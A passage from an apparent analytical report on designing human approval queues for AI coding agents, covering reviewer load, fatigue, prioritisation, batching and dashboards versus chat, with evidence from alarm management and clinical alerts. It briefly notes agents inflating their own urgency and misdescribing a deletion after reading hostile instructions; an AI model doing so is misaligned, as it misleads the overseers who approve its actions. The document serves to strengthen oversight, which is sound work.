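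Averages also don't show the longest waits. Under the same assumptions, about 9 per cent of Screen B's requests would wait more than half an hour, compared with almost none of Screen A's.

### Where the formula misleads

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that requests arrive at random. A team may start a dozen agents after its morning meeting, and the agents may all need approval at about the same time. If 30 requests arrived at once under Screen A, each reviewer would have 15. The average wait would be 14 minutes and the longest would be 28, even though the reviewers would be busy for only 23 per cent of the day.

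Bursts like these are common in industrial control rooms. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) gives an example in which alarms averaged 16.5 an hour overall, but 100.7 an hour during alarm floods (when more than ten arrive in ten minutes) and 7.9 an hour the rest of the time. These figures imply that floods took up about 9 per cent of the time but accounted for more than half of the alarms. A team should therefore work out utilisation for its busiest hour as well as for the day.

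The mean wait also depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean wait under Screen B would be half as long, or just under 6 minutes. If nine requests in ten took one minute and the tenth took 11, the average review would still take two minutes, but the mean wait would be about 18 minutes. A few requests that need investigation can therefore delay many simple ones.

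Other departures from the assumptions shorten the wait. If the two reviewers took requests from one shared queue, the mean wait under Screen B would fall from 11 minutes to about 5, because neither would sit idle while requests waited for the other. Paused agents also make no new requests, so the queue can't grow without limit when the team has only a few agents. The formula describes a queue that has been running for a long time, and a queue that starts empty each morning would not usually have time to build up to an average wait of 38 minutes, even with reviewers busy 95 per cent of the time.

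The calculation is based on each reviewer spending eight hours a day reviewing, with no breaks or other work, but many people who approve agents' actions are also writing code. If the two reviewers could spare only half the day for reviewing, utilisation would be 45 per cent under Screen A and 170 per cent under Screen B.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses a fixed review time of two minutes, but people can speed up when they fall behind. If Screen B's reviewers cut each review to 30 seconds, they would be 21 per cent busy and requests would wait less than ten seconds on average. By these measures the team would seem to have plenty of spare capacity, even though its reviewers had stopped reading carefully. A short queue is a good sign only if the team has other evidence that reviewers still catch harmful requests.

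### A model of a reviewer who tires

The independent researcher Emre Turan has modelled a reviewer whose judgement gets worse as requests accumulate. In the model, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives the reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests as:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Reliability is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C requests, the reviewer stops every dangerous action. Each request after that lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20 per cent, where it stays. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous action at the 50th request and a 20 per cent chance from the 65th onwards.

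Turan labelled 125 possible actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and used rules and a language model to score how risky each one looked. A simulation then sent every action scoring above a threshold to a reviewer and let the rest run. Dangerous actions could get through if they scored too low or if the tired reviewer approved them. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best threshold escalated 64 per cent of all actions and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57 per cent of them through. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold escalated 72 per cent of all actions.

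This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve and no human reviewers. Turan says the result follows from assuming that reviewers get worse as their load increases. Without that assumption, the study's scoring favours escalating almost everything, because it treats letting a forbidden action run as 50 times worse than a false alarm. The evidence on repeated alerts supports some decline, but nobody has measured when it starts, how steep it is or how far a break reverses it. The 125 actions were mostly difficult cases, and two-thirds of them counted as dangerous, so the simulation's best escalation rate can't be used to set the rate for a queue where harm is rare.

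The model is still useful for working out what Screen B would need to work. Suppose harmful requests are spread evenly through the day and reviewers start fresh each morning. With a capacity of 25, they would catch 84 per cent of harmful requests under Screen A and 37 per cent under Screen B, so A would stop about 7.5 harmful actions a day and B about 3.6. Screen B would stop more harmful actions than A only if each reviewer could read about 170 requests a day, nearly six hours' worth, before starting to tire.

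Even a fresh reviewer makes mistakes, which Turan acknowledges as a limit of the model. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publishes failure rates for industrial safety systems that rely on an operator to act. Its guidance *Control systems* gives a typical rate of one in ten for a well-designed system, and no better than one in 100 when designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did far worse, with refusal rates of 17 per cent for the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. At those rates, the example team's reviewers would stop about 1.4 harmful actions a day under Screen A and 0.8 under Screen B.

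Those testers worked under unusual conditions, so the team shouldn't expect exactly these numbers. But Screen B loses its advantage if the catch rate drops by just over 5 per cent, and in the experiment it dropped by about 70 per cent. Unless the team has tested its own reviewers and found almost no decline, Screen A is the better choice.

### Limits from other kinds of work

Research on people who supervise machines suggests that they need more spare time than the waiting formula requires. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. They performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with fewer. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance was likely to fall significantly above 70 per cent utilisation.

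For the example team, 70 per cent would be 336 requests a day, which rules out Screen B. Redirecting a missile under time pressure is very different from reading an approval request, so the exact threshold may not apply to reviewers. Reviewers who are less than 70 per cent busy may still perform poorly, since people can lose concentration when very little happens.

Oil refineries, chemical plants and power stations have stricter limits on how often alarms should reach an operator. The explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 show why these limits are needed. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.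 It also blames poor maintenance, control displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have shut down, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the accident.

Five years later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published alarm limits in a guide known as EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. According to the summary of that standard in Emerson's *Make some alarming moves*, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and an average of two is the most an operator can manage. For the period after a plant upset, EEMUA recommended fewer than ten alarms in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says operators may keep up with ten in ten minutes only briefly,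 and only if the alarms are simple.

VanCamp, who worked for a company that sells control systems and sat on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that these numbers rest largely on what the companies on the committees had found practical, and calls for more human-factors research to check them. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) reports one such check, a 2004 study by Reising, Downs and Bayn that found the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes consistent with what people can mentally process.

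Many plants have exceeded the limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Emerson describes a 20-minute sample from a control room where eight new alarms arrived, twice the manageable rate. The operators acted on two of the new alarms and ignored 12 that were already showing.

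Each of the example team's reviewers would receive about 7 requests an hour under Screen A, 12.5 under the current rules and 25 under Screen B. Screen A is close to the rate described in ISA-18.2 as very likely acceptable, while Screen B is twice the maximum described there as manageable. The comparison is rough because a plant operator may have to diagnose and correct a fault, which takes longer than approving or refusing a request. Operators also have a plant to run between alarms, so the limit probably suits developers who review requests alongside other work better than full-time reviewers. A full-time reviewer who spends two minutes on each request would use 40 per cent of their time handling 12 an hour.

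### Keeping the queue within the limit

A limit on a reviewer's load has little effect unless the team has decided what happens when requests exceed it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer over a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. It also recommends that the system respond to excess requests by slowing the agents down, pausing less important ones or bringing in more reviewers. The report doesn't suggest a number for the limit, so the team would have to choose one and adjust it after testing its reviewers.

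The study of systems that refer uncertain decisions to experts instead uses a method that accepts a higher error rate when experts are short of time, so that fewer cases need review. This keeps the queue short, but in the example, an action that would have gone to a reviewer at ten o'clock might run without review at eleven because the reviewers were busy. Slowing the agents delays their work but keeps the same level of protection, so it is the safer choice for actions that nobody can undo.

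Each request also needs a time limit, as AWS recommends. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for building rules and human checks into agent systems, ties that limit to how long the action stays reversible. If no reviewer answers in time, the system refuses the request by default, which works badly when the queue is overloaded. With a half-hour limit, Screen B could automatically refuse up to about 35 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the agents would have to find another way or stop.

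If the team wanted Screen B's wider coverage, it could add a third reviewer. Utilisation would drop to 57 per cent and the mean wait to less than three minutes, but the team would need eight more hours of staff time a day. Each reviewer would still receive 17 requests an hour, above the alarm industry's maximum, and only one request in 43 would be worth refusing.

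## Putting requests in order and grouping them

Under Screen A, each of the example team's two reviewers receives a request about every nine minutes. If every request interrupts them on arrival, a correction to an internal wiki page interrupts them just as the deletion of a backup does. The team can reduce interruptions without removing anything from the queue. It can merge duplicates, then rank the remaining requests by possible harm and by how soon a decision would come too late to be useful. It can then interrupt reviewers only for the top rank and group the rest. It can also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

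### Merging duplicates

If three agents on the same project each ask to install the same software package, the queue can group their requests into a single entry that a reviewer settles with one decision. The entry should list all three agents, because a wrong approval would let the action run three times.

The team should merge requests only when both the command and the target match, so "delete temporary files" on two different servers needs two decisions. The requests should also be open at the same time. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may have approved out of fatigue. However, when an agent rewords a request that one reviewer has just refused, the new entry should show the earlier refusal, or another reviewer may unknowingly approve it.

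### Ranking by harm and by time

A dangerous request needs a careful answer but not necessarily a quick one, because a paused action does no damage while it waits. An approval request is urgent only when the delay itself causes problems. By contrast, when an alarm goes off in a refinery or a security operations centre, the damage may be growing while someone reads it.

| Request | Harm if wrongly approved | How soon a decision is needed | Treatment |
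|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a faulty change to the live database while customers see errors | Severe | Within minutes | Interrupt a reviewer |
| Delete the folder of old backups | Severe | Before the disk fills up tomorrow | Group, and check first |
| Email a customer who expects a reply by noon | Moderate | By noon | Group, unless noon comes before the next batch |
| Correct a page on the internal wiki | Slight | Within a few days | Group, and check last |

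If the queue also contains actions that have already run, the team should rank those by harm alone, because any damage may be spreading.

The best-known evidence for ranking comes from hospitals. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. Only one centre displayed alerts differently according to their severity. Clinicians there complied with 29 per cent of alerts, compared with 10 per cent at the other centre. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100 and 34 per cent.

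The 100 per cent figure doesn't measure attention, because the first hospital's software used hard stops that didn't let clinicians go ahead. A team would get the same result by forbidding an action. Moderately severe alerts are a better comparison, and for those, compliance was still 29 per cent against 10. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a lecture slide on this comparison, suggests that the tiered hospital did better because fewer of its alerts interrupted people. If that is right, a team that colours its requests red, amber and green but interrupts reviewers for all of them would gain little. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways, and Paterno and colleagues measured how often clinicians complied but didn't assess how often complying was the right decision.

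Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that an alert should interrupt them only as much as its importance warrants. They wanted highly sensitive alerts only for critical situations, whereas the people who governed the system wanted them everywhere. Similarly, whoever is responsible for payments on a software team could easily want every payment in the top rank.

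Recommended proportions help a team resist this. For industrial alarms, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 recommend making about 5 per cent high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. For Screen A's 109 requests, that gives about 5 high, 16 medium and 87 low, so the team would interrupt a reviewer about five times a day. But Screen A flags nine harmful actions a day, so even a perfect ranking would leave about four of them below the top rank, and reviewers still have to read the lower ranks.

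### When the risk score is wrong

A ranking is only as good as the scores it uses, and expert scores can differ widely. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through several drug databases. One database found 766 potential interactions and rated 45 per cent of them major, while another found 1,172 and rated 5.5 per cent major. A hospital that interrupted doctors for every major interaction would do so about five times as often with the first database as with the second.

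A bad score can be worse than none, because people read low-ranked items less carefully. Suppose reviewers would catch half of the harmful requests in an unranked queue. After ranking, they catch 80 per cent of those in the top fifth of the queue and 30 per cent of those in the rest. If x is the share of harmful requests that the score puts in the top fifth, the overall catch rate is:

0.8x + 0.3(1 − x)

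The catch rate is above 50 per cent only when the score puts more than 40 per cent of the harmful requests in the top fifth. A score no better than chance would put 20 per cent there, and the catch rate would drop to 40 per cent. I have no measured values for these figures, so the team would need to find its own by carefully reviewing a random sample of low-ranked requests.

An agent should not set the priority of its own requests, because its purpose is to finish a task, which gives it a strong incentive to describe each request as urgent.

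### Requests that never reach the front

When a reviewer always takes the highest-ranked request next, a low-ranked one may wait indefinitely while new ones keep arriving above it, a problem computer scientists call starvation. This shouldn't happen under Screen A if the two reviewers work on the queue full time, since it takes only 23 per cent of their time. If they are developers who can each spare an hour a day, they can review 60 requests a day between them. That would cover the 22 or so in the top two ranks and 38 low-ranked ones, leaving about 49 low-ranked requests unread every day.

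The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits:

Priority = risk score + (points per hour × hours waited)

If requests are scored from 1 to 10 for risk and gain one point for each hour they wait, a request that scored 2 would overtake a newly arrived 7 after five hours, and every request would eventually reach the front of the queue.

Ageing doesn't give reviewers more time, though. The team in this example would still fall behind by 49 requests a day, and old trivial requests would soon hold up new serious ones. Ageing should move a request forward only within the group that waits, never into the rank that interrupts people. Otherwise, reviewers would start getting phone alerts about wiki pages late in the day.

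### What experiments on batching measured

Batching means holding requests back and presenting them together at set times. Two experiments on phones and email are often cited in its favour.

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-week experiment in which an Android app controlled the notifications of 237 people in India. One group received notifications as usual, one every hour, one at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, and one not at all. People who got three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who got notifications as usual, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often. They also worried more about missing something. Those who received no notifications were more anxious and no more attentive.

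People who received notifications in hourly batches felt less interrupted by them but otherwise did not differ from people whose phones worked normally. This is a problem for review queues, where an hour is already a long time for an agent to wait.

In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress* (Kushlev and Dunn, 2015), 124 adults spent one week trying to check their email only three times a day and another week checking as often as they could. They checked about 5 times a day in the limited week and 13 times a day in the other. They were only slightly less stressed in the limited week, averaging 1.46 against 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, and did not feel clearly more productive.

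Both studies relied mainly on participants' reports of their own stress and attention, and neither gave participants errors to find. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a summary of the phone experiment, notes that the experiment also had no objective measures of learning.

Batching requests might help or hurt a reviewer's ability to catch errors. A reviewer who sits down to a batch has stopped coding and can give it full attention, but must then read many similar messages, nearly all harmless, without a break to recover. I expect short batches to help and long ones to hurt, though nobody seems to have tested this with approval requests.

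### What batching costs the agents

The cost in delay is easier to work out. If requests arrive evenly, each one waits on average for half the interval between batches.

| Screen A, 109 requests a day | As they arrive | Hourly batches | Three batches a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in each batch | 1 | About 14 | About 36 |
| Total review time for each batch | 2 minutes | 27 minutes | 73 minutes |
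| Mean delay before the batch opens | None | 30 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Times each reviewer has to stop other work | About 55 | 8 | 3 |

Requests then wait for their turn within the batch. With two reviewers sharing the work, this adds an average of about 6 minutes per request when batches are hourly and about 17 minutes when there are three a day.

Including the review itself, an average request would take 38 minutes with hourly batches and 99 minutes with three batches a day. By Little's law, about 9 agents would be paused at any moment with hourly batches and 22 with three a day. If a team had only a dozen agents, three batches a day would keep them stopped for most of the day, and they would make far fewer than 109 requests.

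Batching causes the longest delays for agents that need several approvals in a row. If an agent can't make its second request until someone has approved its first, it gets only one approval per batch. Four such approvals would take about half a day with hourly batches, and with three batches a day the agent would not finish until the following day. Batching therefore suits agents that have other work to do while they wait, or that can submit all their requests at once.

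### Choosing the moment to interrupt

Holding notifications until a break between tasks provides some of the benefit of batching with less delay. Fitz and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) in which people who received notifications at random moments during office tasks felt more time pressure and frustration than people left alone, while those interrupted only between tasks did not. Iqbal and Bailey (2008), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks*, later tested software that detected such breaks and held notifications until one came. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately.

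A review queue could do the same by presenting requests when a developer saves a finished piece of code or leaves a meeting. It also needs a maximum wait, because some people work for three hours without a break. Like the batching studies, these experiments are about people's comfort and speed, so they don't show whether reviewers would make fewer mistakes, such as approving the wrong deletion.

The team can also choose when in the *agent's* work to ask. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

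The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time needed to confirm the work so far to the expected time for finding and redoing any mistake. If each step has a chance p of being right, the first mistake falls on step m with probability:

p^(m − 1) × (1 − p)

The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

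In a test with 48 participants and simulated agents, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5 per cent. Most participants (81 per cent) preferred the checkpoints. The checkpoints cut task time by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong early, but saved almost no time when it went wrong in the middle. When the mistake came late, tasks took slightly longer with the checkpoints than without them.

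Mistakes were very common in this study. Six of each participant's seven trials contained one, and the failure rate assumed in the model was between 7 and 12.5 per cent per step. In a 16-step task at ten seconds a step, one extra check after step 8 saves 80 seconds if the agent has made a mistake in the first half, because it doesn't have to redo the second half. When 7 per cent of steps fail, the chance of a mistake in the first half is 44 per cent, so the check saves about 35 seconds on average. If only one step in 200 fails, the example team's base rate, the chance is 4 per cent and the average saving is about 3 seconds, less than most people would need to make the check.

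The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo the step. It can't restore the only good backup after deleting it, so the team has to put a check immediately before the deletion, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions.

In one study, each check took 38 per cent less time when people had to judge only the most recent steps instead of the whole history. This is relevant to grouping, since a reviewer will probably find four requests from one agent's task easier to judge together than four unrelated ones that arrived in the same hour.

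### How grouping turns into bulk approval

The danger of grouping requests is that people approve the group as a whole instead of judging each request. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described such a process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Software flagged tests and treatments that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

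These doctors were confirming refusals, whereas most reviewers in an approval queue confirm that an agent may go ahead. In both cases a person signs off on a decision that software has in effect already made. One Cigna doctor refused about 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or about 4,000 hours at two minutes each.

Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. The company expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so the doctors would seldom have learned of a mistake. One patient, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary.

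Cigna (2023) replied that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it takes place after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, and that it leads Cigna to refuse less than 1 per cent of its claims. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through the process, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, adds that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, and that no more than 50 are sent at a time.

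Both sides therefore mention batches of 50 but disagree about whether the doctors looked at each claim in the batch. The share of claims that Cigna pays automatically is irrelevant to that dispute, and the courts have not settled it. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of a class action proceed but dismissed the legal claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them. A filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) shows that both sides were still gathering evidence that August.

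A team can show reviewers 14 requests together and still require a separate decision on each. Seeing them together may help, because a backup folder stands out in a list of temporary files. The harm comes from letting reviewers approve the whole list with one button. An hourly batch under Screen A contains slightly more than one harmful request on average, so if these arrive at random, a reviewer who approves whole batches will approve at least one harmful request in about two batches out of three.

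Deciding a group with one click is reasonable for merged duplicates, since they are a single decision. Refusing a whole group with one click is also fairly safe, because the agents lose time but nothing runs. For everything else, the queue should start with nothing selected and record a decision for each request. Reviewers can still click through 14 requests without reading them, but they can also refuse one without holding up the other 13.

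### When nobody answers

Some requests will still be waiting when their time limit passes. Since silence can't count as approval, the queue must either refuse them or keep them waiting.

If nobody answers a request, leaving it in the queue is better than refusing it when the agent can save its progress, nothing gets worse in the meantime, and the software checks the facts again before acting. For example, a correction to a wiki page can wait overnight. Refusal is better if the request's description will soon be out of date or the agent is holding up other work. The system should tell the agent that nobody answered, and log this separately from a reviewer's refusal. Otherwise an overloaded team would seem to be refusing many requests that it had not read.

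Neither stopping the agent nor refusing its request is safe in every case. If an agent stops halfway through restructuring a database, the half-finished version may be worse than the old or the new one. Before the agent starts, the team needs to decide how it will get back to a safe state. If an agent asks to cancel a leaked password, refusing leaves the password working. A request like that should go to a second person well before the time limit.

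The time limit also has to fit the batch schedule. With a half-hour limit, half of the requests would expire before a reviewer saw them if batches were hourly, and 81 per cent would if there were three batches a day. The team can avoid this by starting the clock when the batch opens, but requests with a real deadline before then need to reach a reviewer sooner.

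## Choosing between a separate dashboard and the channels people already use

Once the example team has decided which requests come first, it has to decide where reviewers will see them. It can list all waiting requests on a dashboard, a separate page that reviewers open when they choose, or send requests through channels they already use, such as chat, email, phone or code review. People who review between other tasks tend to neglect dashboards and are more likely to respond to requests sent to them. But they may respond without deciding carefully, and a badly built message could let the wrong person approve the wrong action.

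### Why people stop opening dashboards

Even a small effort to reach information changes what people do. In *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (2006), Gray, Sims and colleagues describe an experiment by Gray and Fu in which people programmed a simulated video recorder. One group could see the television show's details at all times. Another group had to move the mouse and click on a grey box to uncover each detail. People made more errors as the information became harder to reach.

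Gray and colleagues propose that over about a third of a second to three seconds, people choose whichever routine saves time, even if it gives worse results overall. Opening a dashboard takes longer and is a more deliberate choice, so the theory doesn't directly cover it. The theory applies better to a reviewer who already has the request open. If the reviewer has to follow a link to see what is in a folder, they may rely instead on a vague memory of what such folders usually contain.

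The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who studied how pilots divide their attention between instruments, proposed that where people look depends on four things: how noticeable a place is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often something new appears, and how much it matters. A closed dashboard is easy to overlook, takes effort to open, and often has nothing new. Under Screen A, the team has about five top-ranked requests a day. If a reviewer opened a dashboard showing only those requests every ten minutes, at least 43 of the day's 48 visits would find nothing new. The reviewer would have good reason to visit less often, and an urgent request would then wait longer.

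A shared list also makes it easy for everyone to assume that someone else is handling an item. Google's slides on its search for software bugs include two related reasons developers left bugs unfixed: the report went to the wrong person, or the results were out of date.

### Warnings about code at Facebook and Google

Facebook made one of the closest comparisons between a separate list and an existing channel. Its static analysis tool, Infer, looks for faults in a program's code without running it. Distefano and colleagues (2019) report in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that the team first ran Infer every night on all the code for the company's Android app. Team members reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers acted on almost none. When the team had Infer comment on new changes during code review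 instead, developers fixed over 70 per cent of the issues it reported. Both approaches used the same analysis and had the same rate of false alarms, which the team believed was below 20 per cent.

Facebook's developers were not surprised, because to act on a report from the nightly list they had to drop the problem they were working on and recall a different one, whereas in code review they already had the code in mind. A comment on a change they had just made was also likely to be relevant to them, while an issue in old code might have nothing to do with their current work. The team had assigned owners to the issues on the nightly list, so naming an owner isn't enough to get a warning dealt with.

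Timing, relevance, placement and the age of the code all changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Faults that remain in old code have already survived testing and use, and may matter less. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers considered 74 per cent of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21 per cent of those found in code already checked in. The 70 per cent figure also doesn't apply to every warning shown in code review. When a later Infer analysis reported faults there in how parts of a program run at the same time, developers fixed only about half of them.

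Google tried three ways of showing developers the results of another tool, FindBugs, and all three failed. In 2006 it ran the tool every night and put the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but developers rarely looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual work and mixed new issues with old ones. Google then filed reports for the most important bugs and, in May 2009, had hundreds of engineers spend a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16 per cent. Many of the rest were real bugs that weren't worth fixing, so getting developers to look at the dashboard would have solved only part of the problem.

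The third attempt put the warnings in code review, as Facebook later did successfully. Google dropped that attempt in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool after too many unhelpful warnings. Google's later system, Tricorder, also shows warnings in code review, each with buttons marked "Please fix" and "Not useful". If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10 per cent of "Please fix" clicks for an analysis tool, the Tricorder team switches that tool off until its developers improve it. By January 2018, people were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

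Google has an even stricter standard for warnings that stop a developer's work by preventing code from compiling, which should never be false alarms. An approval request also stops work, because the agent waits for an answer, yet about 92 per cent of requests under Screen A are harmless. The standards aren't directly comparable, because tests may catch a bug that the warnings miss, while nothing can restore the only good backup once it's lost. But Google's experience suggests that if a team moves a noisy queue into a busy channel, people will soon distrust that channel.

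### Advice that clinicians had to look for

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 trials of systems that give clinicians advice about individual patients. Of the systems that gave advice automatically, 75 per cent improved practice, compared with none of those that required clinicians to seek out the advice.

If 68 per cent of all the systems in the review succeeded, only about six or seven can have required clinicians to seek advice. The review also compared separate trials, so those systems may have differed from the others in other ways. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) looked instead at studies that directly compared automatic advice with advice clinicians had to seek. Clinicians followed recommended practice more often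 when advice was automatic, by a median of 22 percentage points, but this result came from only three studies and the reviewers had low certainty in it. Across all the design features they examined, they found little or no difference in patients' health.

Evidence conflicts on whether automatic advice works better inside the software that clinicians already use. Kawamoto and colleagues found that systems built into record or ordering software succeeded more often than standalone ones, by 37 percentage points. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) analysed 162 trials in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* and found the opposite. The odds of success for advice inside such software were 0.37 times the odds for advice delivered in other ways. If a standalone system had a 70 per cent chance of success, an integrated one would have about a 46 per cent chance.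 Automatic delivery didn't predict success in their analysis.

Roshanov and colleagues suggest that a prompt may lose its effect when it appears among many others. Their trials ran to 2010 and Kawamoto's only to 2003, so record software may have become more crowded with prompts by the time of the later trials. Neither analysis can confirm this explanation, because each compared different systems in different places, but it is plausible, and worrying for a team whose chat program is already full of automated messages.

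Putting alerts in a good position on the screen doesn't stop people from overriding them more often over time either. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied 2.7 million drug alerts at a hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared directly below the prescription as the doctor typed it, without blocking anything. Doctors overrode 62 per cent of them, which is low compared with most hospitals. But the override rate began to climb after about a year, and averaged about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The number of alerts rose around the same time, and the researchers didn't check which overrides were correct.

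### Prescription databases inside and outside the patient record

Many US states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, so a doctor can check what a patient has already received. Clinicians traditionally had to log in to a separate website to do this. Three studies tested changes to different parts of this arrangement.

Neprash, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Integrating Access to a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, randomly assigned 43 Minnesota clinics with 309 participating clinicians to two groups. In one group, clinicians could open the prescription monitoring database from the patient's record without logging in again, and an alert reminded them to check it for patients with several recent opioid prescriptions. Monthly searches per clinician rose from 8.8 to 14.8 in this group and from 6.6 to 6.9 in the other. Allowing for the different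 starting levels, searches rose 60 per cent relative to the clinics without integration. During the trial, Minnesota also began requiring clinicians to search before a first opioid prescription. This applied to both groups but may have had more effect where searching was easier.

The trial introduced easier access and an alert together, so it can't separate their effects. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Integration in the Electronic Health Record* (Hartung, Kassakian and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 clinics in Oregon that introduced one-click access with no new alerts. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 7,872 people that instead left the database on its separate website and emailed clinicians who had been neglecting it.

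| | Easier access | Prompt | Use of the database | Prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neprash and colleagues | Yes | Alert for some patients | 60% greater increase than in control clinics | Not measured |
| Hartung and colleagues | Yes | None added | From 1.4 to 3.9 searches a month per clinician | No overall change in opioids |
| Sacarny and colleagues | No | Email | 38% began or increased use after an email about the law, against 12% without an email | No detectable change |

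Both easier access and prompting seem to get people to look. The Oregon clinics weren't randomised, but the clinicians who had used the database least went from almost no searches to about 2.5 a month, which is hard to explain without the easier access. Clinicians there still made fewer than one search for every four opioid prescriptions, of which they wrote about 17 a month.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. An email about the legal requirement brought in 38 per cent of clinicians, while one about the benefits to patients brought in 26 per cent. Neither email changed how much clinicians prescribed or how often they prescribed in ways that guidelines discourage. In Oregon, though, it became less common for patients to receive at least four opioid prescriptions from at least four prescribers, which is a risky pattern. Many of the other prescriptions may already have been reasonable.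 Still, reviewers who look at requests more often may not refuse more of the harmful ones.

None of these studies involved people approving the actions of AI agents, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a dashboard with messages for such approvals. A developer can ignore a warning about old code without immediate consequences, but an agent that needs approval stays paused until someone answers. A developer waiting for the agent's work will probably answer wherever the request appears. So I expect a move to chat to shorten the wait, but I see little reason in the studies to expect better decisions.

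### How an approval in a chat message works

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, describes a prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. A small model checked each action an agent proposed and approved the routine 90 per cent. Sensitive actions went to the chat program Slack for a person to review. The engineer shelved the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode, which the post promotes, and there are no figures on how well people reviewed the requests. If the example team also sent 10 per cent of its actions to chat, it would send 200 messages a day, which is the number of requests it has now, so the move to chat would not reduce the number of reviews.

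Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder of old backups. After the harness pauses the agent, a separate approval service writes and sends the approval request. The agent shouldn't write the request itself because it might describe the deletion misleadingly, especially if it has read hostile instructions in a file.

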